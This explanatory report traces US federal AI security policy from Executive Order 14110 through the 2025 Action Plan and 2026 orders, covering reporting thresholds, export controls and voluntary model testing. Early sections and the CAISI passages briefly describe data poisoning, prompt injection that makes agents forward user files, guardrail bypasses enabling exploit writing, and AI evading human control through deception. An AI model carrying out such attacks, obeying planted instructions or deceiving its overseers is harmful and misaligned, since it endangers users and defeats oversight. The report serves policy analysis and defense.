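# US federal AI security policy from Executive Order 14110 to the 2025 AI Action Plan

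## What AI security policy covers, and what the 2025 revocation changed

US federal AI security policy consists of the laws, presidential orders, plans and technical guidance the government uses to try to protect artificial intelligence systems from attackers, and to protect everyone else from attackers who use AI. Much of it goes back to October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 order). Since then, two administrations have worked on three tasks: finding out what the most capable AI developers are building, getting AI systems built and run securely, and recording AI vulnerabilities and incidents so that others can learn of them. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The revocation did not end everything the order had started, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order that gives agencies some similar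 work.

### Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them

Some attacks target the AI system itself. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. For instance, someone might seed public code sites with examples that lead a coding model to recommend a malicious software package. In evasion, an attacker alters the input to a model already in use. A few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system classify it as a speed-limit sign. Prompt injection is the comparable attack on chatbots and AI agents. An attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the system that reads it follows them, perhaps by forwarding the user's files. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the ways outsiders can take over a language model.

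Other attackers try to copy a model or extract private data from it. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so an employee who copies them has in effect stolen the model. In distillation, an attacker partly reproduces a model without a break-in by asking it huge numbers of questions and training an imitation on the answers. In data extraction, an attacker obtains private information, for example by getting a chatbot to recite phone numbers from its training text.

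A criminal might use AI to attack an ordinary target such as a hospital, having a model search its software for an unreported flaw and write code to exploit it. Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered this danger under the term "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

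When safeguards fail, an attack on an AI system can enable attacks that use it. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes reports from June 2026 that researchers had found a way around the guardrails on models from the developer Anthropic. This reportedly made it possible to use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working exploit code.

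Attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI need different remedies, however. A developer can harden its own model against theft and manipulation. For AI-assisted break-ins, the people who run hospitals, banks and government networks must do most of the work, and they need to know early what a new model can do. Official uses of the term "AI security" blur this distinction. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), it means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which leaves out attacks that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security and gives the protection of AI from cyberattack as its example. Yet most of the tasks in the June 2026 order it explains deal with defending ordinary computer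 networks, or with models that could help someone break into them.

### Which documents bind whom

Federal AI policy comes in documents of very unequal force. From strongest to weakest:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone Congress chooses to cover | Congress; courts can strike it down | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Regulation | Anyone the underlying statute lets the agency reach | The agency, Congress or a court | Export Administration Regulations |
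| Executive order | Federal agencies | The president or any successor; courts can block it | The 2023 order |
| Recommended action in a plan | Nobody, by itself | The White House | The July 2025 AI Action Plan |
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody, unless a contract or rule adopts it | The agency that wrote it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills and held that a president's power to issue an order must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. In practice, a president who wants to require something of an AI company needs a statute that already lets an agency demand it. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest models. The orders discussed here also share standard closing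 language that requires agencies to act within existing law and available funds and gives outsiders no right to sue over non-compliance.

### The agencies and what they can compel

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models. Neither can compel a company to act, so government testers rely on developers agreeing to show them unreleased models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in agreements with NIST. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the testing.

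The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can issue binding operational directives that require federal civilian agencies to take steps such as patching a flaw by a set date. These directives do not cover military or intelligence systems, and CISA mainly advises private organizations such as hospitals and power companies.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) has authority over the security of "national security systems", meaning military and intelligence networks. The NSA also tests in secret how good AI models are at hacking. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", but the scheme is voluntary, so the label places no obligations on developers. The Treasury Department has power over banks and sanctions, but its new job of forming a clearinghouse for software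 vulnerabilities likewise depends on companies choosing to take part.

The Commerce Department is the agency with enforcement power. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls and can require a single company to get a license by sending it a letter, with no public rulemaking. On June 12, 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic such a letter, requiring a license before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

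Commerce's power to do this is disputed. According to Mayer Brown, the letter relied on a section of the 2018 export-control statute on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation covering goods that might end up with the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But users of these models send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights, and in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. A bill in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that authority. Rozenshtein, a law professor, still found the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because the regulations define "technology" broadly enough that a model's dangerous answers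 might count. According to a reply to that argument on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter named the models themselves and no particular outputs.

A customer of Anthropic sued, but the immediate standoff ended before any court had to rule. Commerce exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and relaxed the controls days later, and Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The head of the bureau later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

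Commerce acted ten days after Trump signed an order with a provision that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing. The two do not strictly conflict, because the provision applies only to that section and Commerce was using a 2018 statute.

### The sequence of orders

- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signs the 2023 order.
- **October 24, 2024.** Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI that the 2023 order had called for.
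- **January 20, 2025.** Trump signs Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", printed in the Federal Register (2025). It revokes 78 executive actions, the 2023 order among them.
- **January 23, 2025.** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It orders a review of everything agencies had done under the 2023 order and calls for an action plan within 180 days.
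- **July 23, 2025.** The White House publishes *America's AI Action Plan* (the Action Plan). Cybersecurity Dive summed up its security proposals as more information sharing, cyber risk evaluations and guidance for the private sector.
- **June 2, 2026.** Trump signs Executive Order 14409 (the 2026 order), in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up voluntary government access to powerful models before release and gives agencies cyber-defense tasks, most of them due within 30 or 60 days.
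- **June 5, 2026.** Trump signs NSPM-11, a new memorandum on AI in national security.

On September 29, 2026, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, so newer federal documents may use "SI" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also unveiled a voluntary AI safety pact with the industry that week (TechSpot, 2026, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*).

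### What the revocation ended and what it left standing

The revocation ended agencies' duties under the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, so a report due that February was no longer required. It did not withdraw documents that agencies had already published. Guidance stays in place until the agency that issued it, or someone above it, withdraws it, and an agreement between NIST and a developer rests on the consent of both parties. The revocation also left the statutes unchanged, so Trump or a later president could still use the powers Biden had told agencies to use.

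The two January orders show that the revocation did not by itself undo the earlier work, because both told officials to go back through it. In Executive Order 14148, Trump told White House officials to review all actions taken under the revoked orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he had officials look specifically for AI actions that might obstruct American dominance in AI, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those. If an agency could not finish at once, it was to grant every available exemption in the meantime. The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Both memoranda remained formally in place until the office replaced them in April 2025, about ten weeks after the order.

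The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) lasted much longer. Biden issued it to carry out a section of the 2023 order, but it was a separate presidential document. It made NIST's AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The institute was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days, and the NSA had 120 days to develop the ability to run classified tests of how well models can hack. Both deadlines fell after Trump revoked the 2023 order, but they remained formally in force.

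Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, had noted that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Instead, Executive Order 14148 included it in a review of all Biden-era national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days. The memorandum remained in force for more than sixteen months after the revocation, until June 5, 2026, when Trump rescinded and replaced it and its associated guidance with NSPM-11.

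NSPM-11, which replaced Biden's memorandum, keeps some of the security work. It directs the NSA and other agencies to offer willing companies help against theft, including by distillation, and to write baseline AI security practices for the national security agencies. But it assigns no task to Commerce, NIST or CAISI, so the testing role that Biden's memorandum had given NIST's institute lost that basis. Outside readers disagree about the change of direction. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two June directives as a turn toward caution, while the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), regards the new memorandum's language on civil liberties as lip service. Both readings can be right, since a government can protect its AI systems better from theft while loosening the rules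 on how it uses them.

### The case for the revocation and the case against

Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order as one line in a long list, under a preamble about diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and gave no reason specific to AI. Trump made the AI argument three days later in Executive Order 14179, which said that existing policies were "barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He used stronger language in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote of having revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". He credited the revocation to Executive Order 14179, although it is actually in 14148. The word "paralyze" is hard to reconcile with the 2023 order's legal effect,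 because most of the order consisted of instructions to agencies and it set up no general system for licensing AI models.

The main objection to the revocation is that it removed the government's only compulsory source of information about the most powerful models and did not replace it. This seems right as far as reporting goes. No new order filled the gap for more than sixteen months, and the 2026 order created only a voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service warns that this scheme could miss a great deal if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review period is too short. It also notes that some of the 2026 order's tasks resemble those in Executive Order 14110.

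The objection is much weaker for guidance and testing agreements, which could stay in effect without the 2023 order. Keeping the order also would not have prevented the confusion of June 2026, because a reporting requirement does not establish how to decide when a model is too dangerous to release. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set the standards and process if the government wants the power to switch models off.

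The date of the revocation therefore explains little about what happened to each of the three tasks. Readers also need to know who had to act, under what authority, what they produced, and which parts are still binding. The mandatory developer reports were the most vulnerable because they would last only as long as a president wanted them.

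## Finding out what frontier developers are building

Developers know much more about their unreleased models than the government does. Biden tried to close that gap by requiring developers to report to the Commerce Department. Since 2025 the Trump administration has relied on developers to voluntarily let officials test their models.

### What the 2023 order made companies report

Section 4.2 of the 2023 order set out the reporting duties. Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute best known for letting a president require factories to fill military orders first. The act also lets the government demand information from businesses about the country's industrial capacity, and makes willful refusal a crime.

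Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one. The reports had to cover:

- **Training.** What the company was training or planned to train, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** Who owned and held the model's weights, and what physical and cyber defenses guarded them.
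- **Red-team results.** Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on it, companies had to report any tests they had run on help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

Section 4.2 required companies to hand over test results, but it did not require them to run tests, and it did not let Commerce stop a release if the results were alarming.

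Companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

A foreign developer could avoid all this by renting American computers, so Biden told Commerce to propose rules for cloud providers under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Providers would have to report the identity of any foreign customer training a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information and check their customers' names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. Commerce proposed the rule in January 2024 but did not finish it before Biden left office.

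### The thresholds in numbers

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, which nobody knows for certain before training it. Biden therefore set interim thresholds based on computing power, which Commerce could later change. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, where an operation is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

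A standard estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the 10²⁶ reporting threshold. Meta published roughly these figures for the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. With 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, just over the threshold. A biological model could be far smaller and still have to be reported, because its threshold is 10²³ and training 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

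The threshold for clusters was 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips provide that much computing power. Such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days at full use, or in about 29 days at a more realistic 40% of full use.

Some press reports mixed up these two units and gave the model threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*. A cluster running at that speed would reach the model threshold in one second, and its speed would be a million times the order's threshold for clusters.

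### What Commerce did with the power

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to report to it. Commerce also ran a pilot survey that year. It did not publish the answers, and the act treats information collected this way as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials learned anything important.

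In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reporting quarterly. A company would notify the bureau if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations or acquired a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau raised the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The comment period closed in October 2024. Commerce never issued a final rule, either before or after Trump revoked the 2023 order.

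### Was computing power the right thing to measure?

The main technical objection was that computing power is a poor proxy for danger. For example, in December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to reason, neither of which adds to the operations used in training.

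Defenders of the threshold reply that a developer can calculate how much computing power a model will use before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. The threshold also triggered only a report, so including a harmless model by mistake would put little burden on its developer. This is a good defense of the threshold as an early warning, but it doesn't address small, efficient models that turn out to be dangerous.

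Some legislators still find the threshold useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, any developer that trains a model past 10²⁶ operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Heavier duties, such as an annual independent audit, would also depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending. A new Commerce official could raise the thresholds by rule (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Raising them would exempt more developers as computing gets cheaper, but it would not extend coverage to models like V3 that fall below the current threshold.

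Critics also argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act, because Congress passed it to secure supplies for national defense, not to supervise software. But Commerce has long used the act to conduct compulsory surveys of industries that matter to defense. That precedent supports a survey of AI developers better than it supports permanent quarterly reporting on safety tests. No court settled the question before the revocation.

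The complaint about burden was weaker. The bureau estimated that the work would take about 5,000 hours a year across all the companies, which is very little for firms that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. Opponents had more reason to worry about the rules that might follow. The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says the 2023 order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

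### Testing by agreement

The Action Plan instead recommended that CAISI test frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed this testing but noted that its value would depend on how agencies carried it out. The plan also recommended that CAISI help gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects, publish guidelines for agencies that want to run their own tests, and check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

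In 2025, CAISI staff found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses software for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the computer systems it had access to in that session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. That September, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow an attacker's planted instructions.

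The ChatGPT Agent case shows that testers with a developer's cooperation can find things a written report might miss. But CAISI has had an unstable year. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, according to TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026).

By October it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with Commerce. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that White House officials had asked the center's staff to report to them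 informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A testing body that answers to the White House can act faster on its findings, but it may find it harder to publish results the president dislikes.

### Why policy shifted in spring 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned bank chiefs about the risks, according to a Reuters report cited in a letter from Rep. Latta's office. The same month, the White House science office warned that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models.

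After a year of promising to remove rules, the administration had reason to want to examine new models before criminals and foreign spies could use them. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, and quotes Trump saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead over China. A May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got access, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order gives it 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

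### What section 3 of the 2026 order sets up

Section 3, in the Federal Register text of the 2026 order, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a testing process and a voluntary framework. Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. The scheme works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Officials measure the model's hacking ability with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold.
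3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get early access partly so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days count back from the release to selected organizations, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public. The order sets no minimum period, so a developer could offer much less time.

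A model qualifies only if it is good at hacking, so one that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Biden's definition covered both dangers.

### A framework few people have read

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration had met its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration had no plans to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Axios also learned that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

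Trump's order calls for classifying the benchmarking process, but not the framework. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmarks secret, since developers could train their models to score just below a published threshold, but keeping the framework secret has costs. Large companies have read the rules, but most open-source developers have not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favors established firms. In October, two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the text (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

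The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

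The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Publication alone would not solve this problem. The article proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently cannot know what would qualify them. Both changes seem compatible with keeping the benchmarks classified.

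### Is it licensing?

Officially, the order does not create a licensing scheme, since section 3 has a clause against reading it that way. The White House presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect critical infrastructure while keeping the country's lead in AI. Just Security, a law and policy site, adds that the order invokes no statute that could support a licensing scheme.

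Critics reply that developers have seen what the government can do to them. Adam Conner makes this case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He points to the June export controls on Anthropic, and to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner concludes that the program is "voluntary" in name only, and worries that a president could use it to secretly reward friends and punish enemies.

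The complaint also comes from the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" regime and argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

This is not licensing in the strict legal sense, because no published law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a covered model. But the critics are right that developers are under pressure, because Commerce still has its export-control powers and a developer that turns down a "voluntary" request has to consider whether Commerce will respond with a letter. The GPT-5.6 episode is weaker evidence about the framework, since it happened a month before officials finished writing it. A better test of the word "voluntary" would be whether the government acts against a developer that declines to take part and releases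 a powerful model anyway.

In the October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists basic points that are still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Several members of Congress want clearer rules. In August five Democratic senators asked what standards and legal powers the administration was using, and how a company could appeal. In their letter, published in Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), the senators accept that the government may have had real security concerns in June. But they warn that unpredictable restrictions push customers toward Chinese models, and argue that a proper review process needs a statute.

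The October letter from Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, is more about capacity. In June, Rounds had told CyberScoop that he had not yet been briefed on the reasoning behind the Anthropic controls. The letter asks for a national response built on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The senators want CAISI to have enough money and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also want CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories to be able to test models independently, alongside qualified private testers.

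Senate negotiators have considered going further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits, but wanted states to stay free to add their own rules. A law like this could amount to an explicit licensing system. Unlike the present arrangement, it could also give companies published criteria and a right to go to court.

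### The two designs compared

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models), or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Hacking ability above a classified threshold |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, though critics dispute this in practice |
| What the government sees | Reports on training, security, weights and test results | The model itself |
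| When | From the planning stage onward | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

Under Biden's design, officials would have months of warning about a huge training run, but they would have to rely on the company's account of what the model could do. They would also miss a small model with exceptional hacking skills. Under Trump's design, government experts could catch that model and examine it directly if the developer brought it in. Under either design, officials would learn little about a Chinese developer that trains a model in China and releases the weights.

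The two approaches would work better together. Compulsory reports could tell officials which models were coming, and so which developers to ask for access.

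## Getting AI systems built and run securely

Pre-release tests can show officials what a frontier model can do, but banks and power companies usually buy AI as a finished product, connect it to their own data and equipment, and run it for years. The choices the maker made before the sale heavily affect how easily an attacker can corrupt that product.

### What secure by design means for AI

Secure by design means the maker builds security into a product from the start instead of leaving users to add it. For ordinary software, this includes reviewing the code for flaws and shipping the product with safe default settings. AI developers have to take these steps too, but a code review misses much of what can go wrong because a model's behavior comes largely from its training data and weights.

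Poisoned training data leaves no malicious line of code that a reviewer might spot, so AI developers have to check the data before training and record where it came from. They also have to guard the model's weights against theft and tampering.

Before release, the developer needs to test its model with hostile inputs. It has to repeat the tests after retraining, which can bring back an old weakness or create a new one. Someone must also monitor the model once it is in use. Its performance can decline even if nobody changes it, because real-world conditions come to differ from its training data, and a sudden drop may be the first sign of an attack.

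### NIST's companion for developers

In section 4.1 of the 2023 order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to write an AI companion to its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of practices for reducing flaws in any kind of software. NIST released the companion, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), on the deadline, July 26, 2024. It goes through the framework task by task, adding advice for AI and rating each task's priority.

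One of its practices is for developers to store model weights separately from training data, monitor them for tampering, and add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption or requiring several people to authorize access. Booth and colleagues also suggest that developers consider barring all human access to the weights. They rate checking data for poisoning as high priority and tracking the data's origin as medium. When the origin is unknown, they say developers should document that.

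The companion is voluntary and does not cover deploying or operating AI systems. NIST issued it under a 2014 statute on federal information security, so it kept its legal basis when Trump revoked the order.

NIST continued this work under Trump. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its standard catalog of security controls to uses such as chatbots and AI agents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which covers protecting AI systems and defending against attackers who use AI. The overlays could have more effect than the companion, because federal agencies already have to apply controls from that catalog.

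### What section 4.3 produced for infrastructure

Section 4.3 dealt with the organizations that run AI. Biden gave the agencies responsible for each critical infrastructure sector 90 days to assess how AI might expose that sector to failures and attacks, and told them to repeat the assessment every year. He also ordered the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects using AI to find flaws in government software.

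The agencies submitted all 17 sector assessments, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that none of them measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Only one assessment gave any likelihoods. Without both estimates, an agency cannot tell whether a rare but severe event poses more risk than a frequent but minor one. Agencies blamed the short deadline, among other things, and the auditors also faulted Homeland Security's instructions.

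The department agreed to fix those instructions. As of February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with completion expected in March 2027. By then the revocation had ended the annual AI assessments, but a 2021 statute still requires the same agencies to assess risks to their sectors in general.

The Treasury's March 2024 report on banks described a widening gap between large banks, which can build their own AI systems, and small ones, which depend on vendors. It also discussed "nutrition labels" that would show banks what data a vendor had used to train a model.

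Homeland Security's guidelines for infrastructure operators followed in April. CISA led the drafting and drew on the sector assessments, which had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. The guidelines use the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework: govern, map, measure and manage. As part of mapping, operators should find out where they depend on AI vendors and agree with them on who will handle which risks, according to a passage quoted by the security company Duo. This is sensible because a utility and its vendor can each assume the other is watching for attacks.

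### The missed step toward binding rules

Biden intended at least some of the guidelines to become mandatory. They were due within 180 days of the order, by April 27, 2024. Within 240 days of their completion, White House officials were to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to mandate them, in whole or in part. Counting from the April 27 deadline, that period ended on December 23, 2024, four weeks before Trump revoked the order. According to SC Media, Homeland Security announced the guidelines on April 29, which would move the end of the period to December 25.

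No mandate appears to have followed. In November 2024, with about a month left, Homeland Security published a framework dividing responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It too was voluntary, as Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported.

Even with more time, officials would have struggled to turn the guidelines into rules. The order required only steps toward a mandate, and each agency would have needed a statute that let it regulate its sector's cybersecurity. The Environmental Protection Agency had run into this problem after telling states in March 2023 to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two industry associations sued, an appeals court paused the policy, and the agency withdrew it that October, the month Biden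 signed the order.

The November framework was also the main product of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which Biden had told the Department of Homeland Security to create. The board included technology executives, infrastructure operators, academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. On January 20, 2025, the acting secretary of homeland security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, citing "misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The department abolished the board itself that March through its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The board would probably have been abolished even if the 2023 order had survived, because the department was acting under a separate Trump order on shrinking the bureaucracy.

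### The Action Plan's security proposals

The Action Plan kept the secure-by-design principle. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the White House wrote that "all use of AI in safety-critical or homeland security applications" should involve secure-by-design systems that can detect shifts in performance and warn of possible attacks such as data poisoning. But the plan did not define "safety-critical" or propose new spending, as CyberScoop noted in *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense*. A small utility therefore could not tell from the plan whether this recommendation applied to it or how it would pay for such a system.

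The plan's specific recommendations were narrower:

- The Defense Department would keep refining its frameworks and toolkits for responsible and generative AI.
- The director of national intelligence would publish a standard on AI assurance, meaning evidence that a system works as intended and resists manipulation.
- Defense, intelligence and NIST officials would write technical standards for data centers able to withstand the most capable foreign governments.
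- Defense, Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies would help leading developers protect themselves against hackers and disloyal insiders.
- CISA would add AI to its incident response playbooks, the procedures that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. Security chiefs would have to consult their agency's chief AI officer, who might be better able to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction.

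The recommendation to help developers has the clearest follow-up. NSPM-11 directs the government to offer that help, but this does not show how much companies have received. It is unclear whether officials had finished the intelligence standard, the data center standards or the new playbooks by December 2026. The White House set no deadlines for these recommendations.

Federal agencies have continued to advise developers. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the renamed CAISI issued voluntary guidance on securing the environments in which companies test their models, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

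### Congress turns to defense contracts

Congress went further than either president on the AI that the Pentagon buys. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, has several provisions on such AI.

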